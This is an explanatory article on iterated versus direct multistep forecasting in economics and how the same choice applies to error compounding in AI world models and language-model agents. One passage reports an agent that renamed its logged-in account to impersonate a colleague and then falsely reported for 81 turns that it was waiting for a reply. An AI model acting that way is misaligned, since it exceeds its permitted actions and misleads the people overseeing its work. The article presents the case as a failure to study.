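# Iterated and direct prediction when agents plan on their own generated outputs

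## Two ways to predict many steps ahead, and why agents face the same choice

Iterated and direct prediction are two ways to forecast a value several steps ahead. Suppose an economist in January needs the unemployment rate for July. With iterated prediction, the economist builds a model that predicts one month ahead, feeds its February forecast back in to get March, and repeats this until July. With direct prediction, the economist fits a model that predicts July's rate directly from January's figures. Econometricians have argued over this choice since the 1960s. The same choice now arises in artificial intelligence, where a robot may plan inside a learned simulation of its surroundings, and a language model may work for hundreds of steps from a record that it mostly wrote.

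Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, open with the same example of unemployment six months ahead. They call a forecast iterated when it comes from applying a one-step model repeatedly, using each prediction as the next input. A direct forecast comes from a model fitted to predict the value h steps ahead from present data, without using predicted values as inputs, where h is the horizon.

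Suppose unemployment is 2 points above its long-run average, and a one-step model fitted to past data predicts that the gap will shrink by 5% a month. The iterated forecast multiplies the gap by 0.95 six times, giving 1.90, 1.81, 1.71, 1.63, 1.55 and 1.47. The economist needs only the last number, but it is calculated from the five before it. For the direct forecast, the economist pairs every month in the data with the month half a year later and finds, say, that 80% of a gap remains, which gives a forecast of 1.60. With unlimited data and a correct one-step model, the two forecasts would agree. If they differ, either the sample is too small to estimate the numbers precisely or the one-step model is wrong about how unemployment changes.

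This kind of error is called misspecification. The true process lies outside the set of models being fitted, so some error remains however much data there is. For example, if unemployment depends on the whole past year and the model uses only last month's data, adding more data will not fix the problem. Forecasters usually compare methods by mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. In theory, iteration tends to have a lower MSFE when the one-step model is right, because it estimates its parameters more precisely, and direct forecasting is more robust when the model is wrong.

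There is also an option in between, the one-step model with a multi-step loss. In use it is iterated like any other one-step model. The fitting is different. The economist no longer picks 0.95 because it best predicts next month, but looks for the number b whose powers b, b², b³ and so on best match what happened one, two, three and more months later. Written out, b minimises the sum, over all dates t and all horizons h up to the longest one of interest, of

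(y(t+h) − b^h · y(t))²

where y is the gap from the average.

The idea of fitting for the horizon goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1961 and the economist Lawrence Klein in 1968. Chevillon (2005) recounts in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting* that Cox compared two simple forecasting rules and showed that if the average of a series can shift, the best settings for the rule depend on how far ahead one is forecasting. Klein proposed the formula above and tried it on the Wharton model, a large model of the US economy, where it cut the average error two steps ahead from 6.29% to 5.33%. His estimator belongs to the in-between kind because it still fits one-step parameters, though histories often list him among the founders of direct forecasting. Chevillon remarks that "direct" was long used for both kinds. Later forecasters added other mixtures. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad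 survey of the field, describes one that first iterates and then fits a direct model to the remaining errors.

### From forecasts to agents

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. For example, given an image of a table and the command to push a cup to the left, it predicts an image, or a compressed description, of the table afterwards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads and try out actions there first.

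A planning program looks twenty pushes ahead by repeatedly feeding the world model's predictions back into it. The resulting sequence of predicted states, called a rollout, amounts to an iterated forecast with actions added. Small errors in a cup's position or speed carry into the next prediction, and the team at Shanghai warns that these errors can build up until the predicted sequence is physically impossible.

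Such a rollout runs in open loop, without new observations. In closed loop, real observations arrive along the way, and each can replace a predicted state. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports this difference in ordinary time series too. Compared with a run that receives the true values at every step, the error grows with the number of times a model's output is fed back as input.

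Autoregressive language models are iterative by construction. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and compute the probabilities for each token from all the text before it, including their own earlier tokens. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes long reasoning in the same way, with the model drawing each step from a state that consists of the problem and everything it has generated so far. A forecaster usually feeds back an average, whereas a language model feeds back one particular draw, which becomes part of the text.

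An agent, in the current sense, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs this loop. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a wrong statement at step 5 is still there at step 50.

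Anthropic's coding agent works in the same way. According to Claude Code's *How the agent loop works*, "everything accumulates" in its context, including instructions, conversation, tool inputs and tool outputs. When the context nears its limit, the program replaces older messages with a summary. After that, the context may hold only a generated description of a test or search result instead of the actual output, and a larger share of the record comes from the model itself.

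The closest such an agent can come to direct forecasting is to return to the original material instead of building on its last conclusion, for example by rereading a file rather than relying on an earlier remark about it, or by redoing a calculation from the data. Liu and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each approach. Suppose the third step of a calculation fails. If the first two were right, starting over discards correct work and may get it wrong the second time. Keeping the first two steps saves effort, but if one of them was wrong, every new attempt at the third starts from that error.

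### Three things called compounding error

People who worry about long runs often say that errors compound, which can mean any of three different processes. A simple task devised by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* lets us distinguish them. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and states the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The table shows six turns of an invented run.

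| Turn | Number to add | Correct total | One slip | Two slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 37 | 47 (slip) | 47 (slip) |
| 4 | 8 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 5 | −20 | 25 | 35 | 45 (slip) |
| 6 | 17 | 42 | 52 | 62 |

In the simplest case, a model makes mistakes independently and at a constant rate. If it gets each turn right with probability p, the chance of t turns without a mistake is p^t. At 99% accuracy per turn, a 100-turn run has no mistakes about 37% of the time. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to find the run length at which the success rate drops to one half, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The hazard, which is the probability of failing at a given turn given no earlier failure, is the same at every turn, so long runs fail more often only because they contain more turns.

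A carried error is a wrong value that later steps process correctly and so pass on. In the "One slip" column, the model adds 30 to 7 and gets 47. It does every later addition correctly, but each total is still 10 too high. Counting wrong totals gives four mistakes. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the update is correct, regardless of the total it started from, so on their measure the run contains one mistake. A user who needs the final total would still get 52 instead of 42.

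Self-conditioning occurs when a model becomes more likely to make a new error because its context contains its own earlier errors. The new mistake at turn 5 in the "Two slips" column might be an example, but one run cannot establish the effect because the second slip could be bad luck. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon* that a model is more likely to make an error at one reasoning step if it made one at the step before. That doesn't establish self-conditioning either, because hard problems produce clusters of errors on their own. The cleaner test is to plant errors in the record and see how later steps change, which is how Sinha and colleagues found the effect.

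Self-conditioning starts only after a first mistake, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run. For the same reason, that chance is p^t even if the steps are not fully independent, as long as a run with no mistakes so far gets its next step right with probability p. Self-conditioning affects how many more mistakes follow the first and whether the run can still recover.

Scoring can also blur the distinction. *ReCAPA* (2026) defines an error propagation rate as the probability of an error some number of steps after a first error, minus the same probability in a matched run without that first error. A rate near zero means the damage stays contained, and a negative rate means the agent becomes more careful or more accurate after an error. If every turn with a wrong running total is scored as an error, a single carried error pushes the rate close to 1, even if the model never makes another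 mistake. Scoring only the update made at each turn excludes carried errors from the rate.

A linear forecast with fixed coefficients can show carried error and has no counterpart of self-conditioning. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026), on weather models, splits the error at each step into new error and error propagated from earlier steps. For a linear one-step model with coefficient b the split is exact:

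error at the next step = b × (error at this step) + new error

The running total is the case b = 1, where a carried error of 10 stays at 10. After ten steps, the same error shrinks to about 6 with b = 0.95, as in the unemployment example, and grows to about 26 with b = 1.1. In all three cases b is constant, and new errors are no larger after a bad forecast than after a good one. A language model's weights are also fixed, but the text in its context, including any earlier mistakes, changes how it handles the next input. Learned world models are an intermediate case, because a wrong predicted state can take them into situations that their training data hardly covered, where their new errors are larger.

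### Where the analogy is loose

An economist's forecast of July's unemployment barely affects July's unemployment, but an agent's actions change what comes next. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. A mistaken belief can therefore become a fact about the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Erasing the false belief from the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back. It is also unclear what a direct forecast 200 steps ahead would refer to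 here, since the outcome depends on actions the agent has not yet chosen.

The other difference, which helps the agent, is that most agents receive real observations between steps. In the terminal tasks of *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), the program inserts the terminal's output word for word into the next context, and the deployed agent never generates that part of the record. An agent that runs the tests after each edit is more like an economist who waits for each month's official figure before forecasting the next than the one iterating from January to July. The running-total task gives the model new numbers at every turn but never the correct total, so its results probably overstate how far errors carry forward in a job where the agent can look things up.

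How much the observations help depends on what they cover and on whether the agent uses them. A test result can correct a belief about the code but may not correct a misreading of what the user wanted, or a plan based on that misreading. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because all of them were failures, the figures don't measure how often agents notice such evidence and correct the error. Many of the runs also come from older systems, such as Microsoft's Magentic-One from 2024, and current agents may well do better.

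## Why iteration amplifies bias and direct forecasting adds variance

An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values, or lags. With a single lag it has the form

y(t+1) = a · y(t) + e(t+1)

where y is the distance from the long-run average, e is a random shock that nobody can foresee, and a is the persistence, the share of today's gap that carries over to the next period. In the unemployment example the fitted persistence was 0.95. Substituting the equation into itself gives the value h periods ahead:

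y(t+h) = a^h · y(t) + e(t+h) + a · e(t+h−1) + … + a^(h−1) · e(t+1)

The shocks have not happened yet, so the best forecast is a^h · y(t). A forecaster who does not know a must estimate a^h. The iterated forecast raises the slope of the one-step regression to the power h, and the direct forecast uses the slope of a regression on the value h periods earlier. Chevillon reports that the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry described this in 1996 as a contest between a power of an estimate and an estimate of a power.

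Either number can be wrong because of bias, where it settles on the wrong value no matter how long the series is, or variance, where it scatters around the right value from one sample to the next.

### The cost of a wrong one-step model

Scale the series so that its variance is 1, and write ρ(h) for the correlation between values h periods apart. A forecast of the form c · y(t) then has an MSFE of

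1 − 2c · ρ(h) + c² = [1 − ρ(h)²] + [c − ρ(h)]²

No forecast that uses one lag can avoid the part 1 − ρ(h)². The part [c − ρ(h)]² is the penalty for using a coefficient c other than ρ(h). With unlimited data, the slope of the direct regression is exactly ρ(h), so the direct forecast has no penalty. The slope of the one-step regression is ρ(1), and iteration turns it into ρ(1)^h. The two forecasts agree if the series is a one-lag autoregression, because ρ(1)^h then equals ρ(h), but they differ for most other series.

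The same reasoning works with more lags. An iterated forecast from a model with k lags reduces to a weighted sum of the last k values. The direct forecast is also a weighted sum of those values, but its regression minimizes MSFE at horizon h. In large samples, an iterated forecast therefore can't beat a direct forecast with the same lags, a result that Marcellino and colleagues trace to the statistician David Findley in 1983. Iteration can win when the two models use different lags or when estimation error matters.

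Suppose a signal has persistence 0.9, but the forecaster observes only y, the signal plus new measurement noise each month, as with an unemployment rate estimated from a monthly survey. The signal makes up 80% of the variance of y. The noise is uncorrelated from month to month, so the autocorrelation of y at lag h ≥ 1 comes only from the signal and is ρ(h) = 0.8 × 0.9^h. The coefficient in the one-step regression is ρ(1) = 0.72. The table shows how a one-lag model performs with unlimited data. Always predicting the average would give an MSFE of 1.

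| Horizon | Iterated coefficient | Direct coefficient | Iterated MSFE | Direct MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.981 | 0.922 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

At horizon 5 the direct coefficient is 0.9^5 × 0.8 and the iterated one is 0.9^5 × 0.8^5. The factor 0.8 discounts the reading for its noise. The forecaster takes only one noisy reading, so the discount should apply once, but iteration applies it at every step, as if each predicted value were another noisy reading. Comparing the two methods one step ahead would not reveal the problem, because at horizon 1 both models are the same and 0.72 is the best coefficient a one-lag model can have. However, successive one-step errors have a correlation of about −0.19, which a routine check for autocorrelation would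 detect in a long enough series.

In this example, the iterated forecast returns to the average too early, and its MSFE never rises above that of predicting the average, so its errors don't explode as people often expect. The penalty is largest at a horizon of six and then shrinks, because both coefficients approach zero. Clements and Hendry made the same point about stationary series in general, which keep returning to a fixed average with a fixed spread. Far enough ahead, there is little left to predict, so the methods give similar forecasts.

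How long that takes depends on the series. Chevillon describes simulations in which George Tiao and Ruey Tsay (1994) fitted a small, wrong model to a series whose correlations die out extremely slowly, once with the usual one-step loss and once with a multi-step loss. The multi-step loss improved the MSFE by about 6% four steps ahead, 26% at 20 steps and 70% at 100. The gain is much smaller for a series made up of the current shock and a fraction of the previous one. Rajendra Bhansali's formula, which Chevillon also gives, shows that when a one-lag model forecasts this series two steps ahead, the iterated MSFE is at most 6% above the direct one, even though the model is plainly wrong.

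### Overestimates are worse than underestimates

The penalty formula also shows when iteration produces large errors. Suppose a series has persistence 0.9 and no measurement noise, and a forecaster iterates an estimated coefficient 20 times. With the correct coefficient, the MSFE is 0.985. With 0.72 it is 1.000, so an underestimate of 0.18 barely raises the error 20 steps ahead. With a coefficient of 1, every forecast equals today's value, and the MSFE is 1.76. With 1.05, the forecast grows to 2.65 times today's value, and the MSFE is 7.4.

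The direction of the one-step model's error matters. An iterated forecast that fades too fast loses, at worst, whatever could have been predicted, but one that fades too slowly, or grows, can be much worse than no forecast. Measurement noise in a single series lowers the estimated persistence, so it leads to the milder error of fading too fast.

### More lags can beat a direct forecast

The forecaster in the noisy-signal example could also improve the one-step model by adding a second lag, since several noisy readings give a better estimate of the signal than one. The one-step regression then gives weights of about 0.53 and 0.27 to the last two values. Iterated to horizon 5, this model has an MSFE of 0.772, compared with 0.762 for the direct forecast with two lags, so the gap shrinks from 0.078 to 0.011.

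The two-lag iterated forecast is also slightly better than the one-lag direct forecast, at 0.772 against 0.777. Findley's result doesn't rule this out, because the two forecasts use different numbers of lags. The direct forecast removes the repeated discount but still relies on a single noisy reading, while the iterated forecast's second lag reduces the effect of the noise. The best linear forecast from the whole past gets about 0.759 here, and both methods approach that figure as the number of lags grows.

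When no finite number of lags describes a series exactly, the direct method has a narrow theoretical advantage. Bhansali's *Asymptotically Efficient Autoregressive Model Selection for Multistep Prediction* (1996) derives a lower bound on the MSFE that direct forecasting can reach when the forecaster chooses a separate number of lags for each horizon. Marcellino and colleagues note that this bound is lower than the bound for any iterated forecast. But Chevillon cites another of Bhansali's results, that the estimates from the two methods end up with the same distribution if the number of lags grows with the sample at a suitable rate. The advantage therefore depends on how the forecaster chooses the lags, and it may be very small when the one-step model has many of them.

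### The cost of estimating each horizon separately

Now suppose that the one-lag model is right. In large samples both methods centre on the correct a^h, and they differ only in how widely their estimates scatter. With T observations, the variance of the estimate of a is about (1 − a²)/T. A small error in that estimate changes its h-th power by h · a^(h−1) times as much, an approximation known as the delta method. Squaring this factor gives the variance of the iterated coefficient:

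h² · a^(2h−2) · (1 − a²) / T

For the direct coefficient, Bartlett's formula, the standard result on the sampling variance of correlations within a time series, gives

[(1 + a²)(1 − a^(2h)) / (1 − a²) − 2h · a^(2h)] / T

At horizon 5 the numbers are as follows.

| Persistence | Iterated coefficient variance | Direct coefficient variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07/T | 1.66/T |
| 0.9 | 2.04/T | 2.72/T |
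| 0.99 | 0.46/T | 0.47/T |

With persistence 0.5, the true five-step coefficient is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. With 100 observations, the direct estimate is typically off by about 0.13, four times the true coefficient, and the iterated estimate by 0.03. Iteration shrinks the error in the one-step estimate here because it multiplies that error by roughly h · a^(h−1), which is only 0.31. With persistence 0.9 the factor is 3.3, so iteration magnifies the error, but the direct estimate is still noisier.

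The direct regression is noisy because it treats a^5 as a number unrelated to a. It has to estimate the effect of today's value on the value five periods later, which also depends on the five shocks in between. Neighbouring observations share most of those shocks. The stretches from January to June and from February to July have four of their five monthly shocks in common, so a hundred overlapping stretches contain far less information than a hundred separate ones. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2010), in *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, propose an estimator that recovers some of the lost precision by splitting the data into non-overlapping sets and estimating them jointly. They also point out that if the forecaster imposes every link between the horizons that the one-step model implies, the direct regressions produce the same estimates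 as the one-step model.

Ing (2003), in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, worked out the general case for forecasters who estimate a model on the same stationary series they then predict. According to Chevillon, the iterated forecast has the lower MSFE in large samples if the model has at least as many lags as the true process, though unnecessary lags make both methods less accurate. If the model has too few lags, the direct forecast is more accurate. Greenaway-McGrevy (2013), in *Multistep Prediction of Panel Vector Autoregressive Processes*, found that iteration with enough lags has the same advantage in models that follow many units at once, such as countries or firms.

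However, Chevillon and Hendry found that direct forecasts of a stationary series with positive persistence were more efficient in large samples, even with a correct model. They estimated the direct equation with a more elaborate procedure that allows for the correlated errors. Their result is hard to reconcile with the standard theory. When the shocks follow a normal distribution, one-step least squares already reaches the lowest variance that any such estimator can have, as Chevillon also notes in a survey. The derivation lets the horizon go to infinity, where the forecasts approach the average, so the result probably matters little for a choice at five or ten steps.

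### Weighing bias against variance

When y has variance 1, estimating a coefficient raises the MSFE by roughly the variance of the estimate. For persistence 0.5 and 100 observations, the direct method adds 0.017 and the iterated method 0.001 to an unavoidable MSFE of 0.999. For persistence 0.9, they add 0.027 and 0.020 to an unavoidable 0.651. Choosing the direct method when the one-step model is adequate therefore raises the MSFE by 1% to 2%, at least with one lag. Each further lag adds another coefficient to estimate at every horizon.

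In the noisy-signal example, by contrast, bias adds 10% to the error of the one-lag iterated forecast at horizon 5, however long the series is. The same variance formulas give the direct method an extra variance of about 1.1/T. This would cancel the bias gap of 0.078 at 14 observations, which is too few for the formulas to be reliable, so the direct forecast is more accurate with any realistic amount of data. With two lags, the bias gap is only 0.011, and the same extra variance would cancel it at about 100 observations, or just over eight years of monthly data. A modest improvement to the one-step model can therefore reduce the direct method's clear advantage to almost nothing.

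A forecaster can usually spot and fix a gross fault in the one-step model, so the faults that remain are the ones the sample is too short to reveal. Frank Schorfheide modeled this by assuming a fault that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the sample size. The squared bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as the variance does, so the trade-off between them remains as the sample grows.

In the one-lag case, if the fault shifts the iterated five-step coefficient by d/√T from its correct value, the squared bias is d²/T. The direct method's extra variance is 1.58/T at persistence 0.5 and 0.67/T at persistence 0.9, so the direct forecast is better if d² exceeds 1.58 or 0.67 respectively. With 100 observations, those thresholds correspond to shifts of about 0.13 and 0.08 in the coefficient. The shift in the noisy-signal example was 0.28. More data doesn't settle which method is better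 for a fault of this kind, because the shift shrinks at the same rate as the standard errors of the estimates.

Forecasters don't know how badly their model is misspecified, so they have to estimate which method is better. Schorfheide (2005), in *VAR forecasting under misspecification*, studied vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's lags. He concluded that under severe misspecification it is better to use the multi-step loss to estimate the parameters as well as to judge the forecasts. He also proposed a criterion that chooses the number of lags and the estimation method together, by estimating the multi-step error of each combination. Choosing them together matters because adding lags can substitute for changing the method. In the noisy signal example, a forecaster limited to one lag will prefer the direct method, but might not need it if more lags were allowed.

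*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) adds a further option, shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards a prior guess, accepting some bias to reduce variance. Forecasters commonly choose the amount of shrinkage that makes the observed data most probable under the model. The paper argues against this when the model may be wrong, because a good one-step fit may not give good multi-step forecasts. It proposes criteria for choosing the shrinkage, the lags and the type of forecast together, based on estimates of the multi-step error.

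### Unit roots

A series with a persistence of exactly 1 has a unit root. Its shocks never fade, and it has no average to return to. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a new shock. Many economic series behave roughly like this, and much of the theoretical case for direct forecasting relies on such series.

Clements and Hendry examined a random walk whose successive shocks are negatively correlated, forecast with a one-lag model that ignores the correlation. Measurement noise on a random walk produces this correlation, because a reading that is too high by chance makes the series appear to jump up and then fall back. Their setting is therefore the noisy-signal example with the persistence raised from 0.9 to 1.

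The correct coefficient at every horizon is now 1. In large samples, the amounts by which the estimated h-step coefficients miss it are, as Chevillon sets out,

iterated: (h · A + h · m) / (D · T)

direct: (h · A + m) / (D · T)

Here A and D are random quantities common to both methods, D is always positive, and m is the effect of the neglected correlation. Iteration multiplies that effect by h, while the direct regression includes it once. If each shock reverses half of the previous one, m is −2, so at horizon 5 the neglected correlation contributes −10 to the iterated numerator and −2 to the direct one. The noisy signal showed the same pattern, with 0.8^5 for iteration and 0.8 for the direct method. Unlike in that example, both errors shrink as T grows, so the direct method's advantage is limited to samples of moderate size.

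Their simulations suggest that the direct method can beat iteration only when the shocks are correlated and the forecaster estimates the coefficient instead of setting it to 1. When either condition was missing, the two methods did about equally well. For stationary one-lag series with a correct model, a direct estimate two steps ahead was no better than the squared one-step estimate in samples of 10 to 100.

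One remedy is to impose the unit root, which leaves nothing to estimate, but this is risky. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) reports simulations in which a wrong number of lags, or too few unit roots, did little harm to forecasts, while too many unit roots badly damaged the long-range ones. This is the same asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. If the forecaster rounds a persistence of 0.9 up to 1, the forecasts never return to the average.

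### Structural breaks

Breaks, meaning lasting changes in how a series behaves, are the other main argument for direct forecasting. For example, a long series of pure noise might have an average that jumps once, halfway through, with the jump accounting for 20% of the total variance. A forecaster who overlooks the jump will find a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbouring values, and also between values five periods apart, because both values in a pair usually lie on the same side of the jump. The direct coefficient at horizon 5 is 0.2, so the direct forecast captures a little of the new level and its MSFE is 0.96. A one-lag model cannot represent correlation that doesn't fade with distance, so the iterated coefficient is 0.2^5, practically zero, and the MSFE is 1.00.

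A forecaster who noticed the jump and used the average since then would have an MSFE of 0.80. The direct forecast captures only a fifth of the possible gain. It offers some protection against a fault the forecaster has missed, but finding the fault helps much more.

Chevillon concludes from the literature that direct forecasting helps mainly with non-stationary series, including those with breaks or unit roots. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, go further and say that gains in finite samples require both non-stationarity and misspecification. This is too strong as a general rule. The noisy signal with persistence 0.9 is stationary, yet with 200 observations the one-lag direct forecast should still beat the iterated one by about 0.07. The rule is more believable for forecasters who choose their lags sensibly, since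 a few more lags remove most of that gap.

Hännikäinen (2014), in *Multi-step forecasting in the presence of breaks*, simulated series with several kinds of breaks and found that the iterated method typically did best in unstable conditions, especially when the breaks were small. The type and timing of the break affected the ranking. The iterated method probably did better with small breaks because they add little bias, while the direct method's extra variance remains. Timing may also contribute, because in monthly data a one-step regression gets its first pair of values from the new regime one month after the break, while a twelve-step regression gets its first pair after twelve months. If the break comes after the date of the forecast, neither method has any data on it.

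### When the two forecasts coincide

Most of these comparisons change both how the forecaster estimates the parameters and whether predictions go back into the model. McElroy (2015), in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, separates the two. For a broad class of linear models, he proves that both methods give the same forecast if they use the same model and parameters and have the whole past to work from. This holds even if the model is wrong. Under the model, the best January forecast for March equals the best January prediction of the forecast that will be made for March once February's value is known, and iteration computes that prediction.

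Iterated and direct forecasts can differ slightly when the past is finite. McElroy fitted a standard seasonal model to US retail sales of women's clothing from 1992 to 2001, then used the same parameters to make both iterated and direct forecasts for the next 72 months. Log sales ranged from about 7.5 to 8.5, and the two sets of forecasts always differed by less than 0.0002.

In these models, then, feeding predictions back does no damage of its own. The damage in the noisy-signal example came from fitting the coefficient to a one-step target and then using it for a five-step one. A one-step model with a multi-step loss avoids it. If the forecaster fits b so that b^5 best matches the value five periods later, b comes out at 0.861. Iterating this five times gives 0.47, which is the direct coefficient. (Findley noted a case where the trick fails. If the horizon is even and the correlation at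 that distance is negative, no real number b has the required power.)

The coefficient of 0.861 is less accurate at other horizons. One step ahead, it gives an MSFE of 0.501, compared with 0.482 for the ordinary coefficient of 0.72. If the one-step model is right, fitting it with a multi-step loss only loses precision, as H. N. Johnston showed in 1974 for the models then common in economics. The multi-step loss can also have several local minima even when the model is correct and the one-step loss has only one, so a fitting program may stop at a poor solution.

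McElroy uses "direct" to mean fitting with a multi-step loss of this kind. On the clothing series, it changed the parameters a great deal. The one that governs how slowly the seasonal pattern changes was 0.445 with one-step fitting and 0.912 with twelve-step fitting, which makes the pattern far more stable and the forecasts more cautious. Sales drifted upwards after 2003, and the cautious forecasts did worse over the whole period. McElroy warns against reading much into one series, because a different test period can reverse the ranking. He expects one-step fitting to do better when a new trend has just begun, and multi-step fitting to do better when an established pattern continues and the forecaster should ignore small swings.

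McElroy's large-sample calculations for wrong models are more informative than the single series. Fitting for two steps ahead barely improved two-step forecasts of trending series. For monthly seasonal series, fitting for twelve steps reduced the twelve-step MSFE by roughly 15% to 25% in two of the wrong models he tried, but it made one-step forecasts worse, in some models much worse. That may be worthwhile for a forecaster who needs only next year's figure, but he found that the one-step fit tends to work best overall for one who needs every month in between.

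## What decades of economic forecasts show

Whether bias or variance matters more in practice depends on how wrong forecasters' one-step models usually are, which only real data can show. Few people had checked before the mid-2000s. Marcellino and colleagues ran a far larger comparison than any they knew of. The largest earlier one covered nine US series, and its author, Kang, concluded in 2003 that direct forecasting "may or may not improve forecast accuracy".

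### A contest on 170 series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002 (their 2004 working paper used 171). The series fall into five groups: output and sales; employment; construction and orders; interest rates and asset prices; and prices, wages and money. Starting in January 1979 for most series, they fitted iterated and direct models to the data up to that month and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They repeated this each month, adding the new data, until the end of 2002. The data were later revisions, not the figures a forecaster would have seen at the time.

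They chose the number of lags in four ways: fixed at 4, fixed at 12, or selected from 0 to 12 by one of two statistical criteria, AIC and BIC. Both criteria weigh a better fit against the extra coefficients, but BIC penalises extra lags more heavily, so it tends to pick fewer. The table gives the direct MSFE divided by the iterated MSFE, averaged over all the series. A number below 1 favours direct forecasting.

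| Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

On average, the two methods are within about 3% of each other up to a year ahead. At two years, iteration does better by 5% to 10% under every lag rule. Individual series vary much more than the averages. With 12 lags at 24 months, direct forecasting was at least 29% worse for a tenth of the series and at least 7% better for another tenth. Marcellino and colleagues also compared all eight combinations of method and lag rule on each series. An iterated forecast did best for 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months.

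Some of these differences could be due to chance. To check, they generated 200 artificial versions of the data set in which the iterated model was correct by construction, and repeated the comparison on each. With 4 lags, the real three-month ratio of 0.99 was lower than almost all the simulated ratios. So the short one-step models are misspecified, but the 1% gain is too small to matter to a forecaster.

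With 12 lags, the real ratios were higher than practically all the simulated ones, so direct forecasts did even worse than they would have against a perfect one-step model. Ordinary estimation noise in a stable economy can't explain that. Perhaps shifts in the economy did more harm to the noisier direct estimates, but the simulations don't test this.

They repeated the exercise with two-variable models on 2,000 randomly drawn pairs of series. Direct forecasting then had twice as many lag coefficients to estimate at each horizon, and it did worse than iterated forecasting by a wider margin. With 12 lags at a 24-month horizon, the ratio rose from 1.10 for the one-variable models to 1.16.

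### Prices, wages and money

The 35 series on prices, wages and money behaved differently. With 4 lags, the average ratio for this group was 0.96 at 3 months, 0.90 at 6, 0.87 at 12 and 0.90 at 24, so direct forecasting won clearly. With 12 lags, the ratios were 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.04. (Marcellino and colleagues describe the 12-month figure of 1.00 as statistically significant, but their table gives it a p-value above 0.995, so this looks like a slip.)

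Comparing all the forecasts with the same benchmark shows whether the extra lags improved the iterated forecast or worsened the direct one, which can't be determined from a ratio of 1.00 alone. If the 12-month MSFE of the iterated forecast with 4 lags is set to 1, the average is 0.87 for the direct forecast with 4 lags, 0.80 for the iterated forecast with 12 lags, and 0.79 for the direct forecast with 12 lags. Adding lags therefore helped more than switching to the direct method did, and doing both was barely better than adding lags alone.

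The reason is that these series contain a lot of short-lived noise. Marcellino and colleagues fitted models to the eight wage and price series on which direct forecasting had helped most, allowing part of each month's surprise to reverse in the next month. For consumer prices of clothing, the estimated reversal is 93%, so if clothing inflation is one point higher than expected, only 0.07 of a point lasts.

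In a series like that, the best forecast of future inflation is a weighted average of past inflation in which the weights shrink by 7% with each month further back. The last 4 months carry 25% of the weight and the last 12 months carry 58%. A model with 4 lags therefore has the same fault as the short models in the noisy-signal example, and using 12 lags removes much of it. For the other 135 series, short models were adequate, and the iterated forecast with 4 lags or with the number of lags chosen by BIC was most often the best.

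Economists disagree about whether to model inflation itself or its month-to-month change. For prices, wages and money, comparisons of iterated and direct forecasts gave similar results either way. When Marcellino and colleagues modelled the change, the iterated and direct forecasts with 12 lags tied at 0.77 of the benchmark at 12 months.

### Less data and more predictors

Pesaran and colleagues used the same 170 series but estimated their models on only the most recent 10 or 20 years at each date, which makes the effect of estimation noise easier to see. For single-series models with AIC, the direct method's MSFE two years ahead was 21% higher than the iterated method's with 10 years of data and 9% higher with 20 years. With 20 years of data, the methods tied at three and six months ahead. These results are what we would expect if variance is the main weakness of direct forecasting.

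They also tried models with outside predictors. Using all 170 series at once would require far too many coefficients, so they condensed each of the five groups into a single factor, a weighted average that captures most of the group's common movement. An iterated forecast has to predict future values of these factors, while a direct forecast needs only today's values, so iterating adds more possible sources of error.

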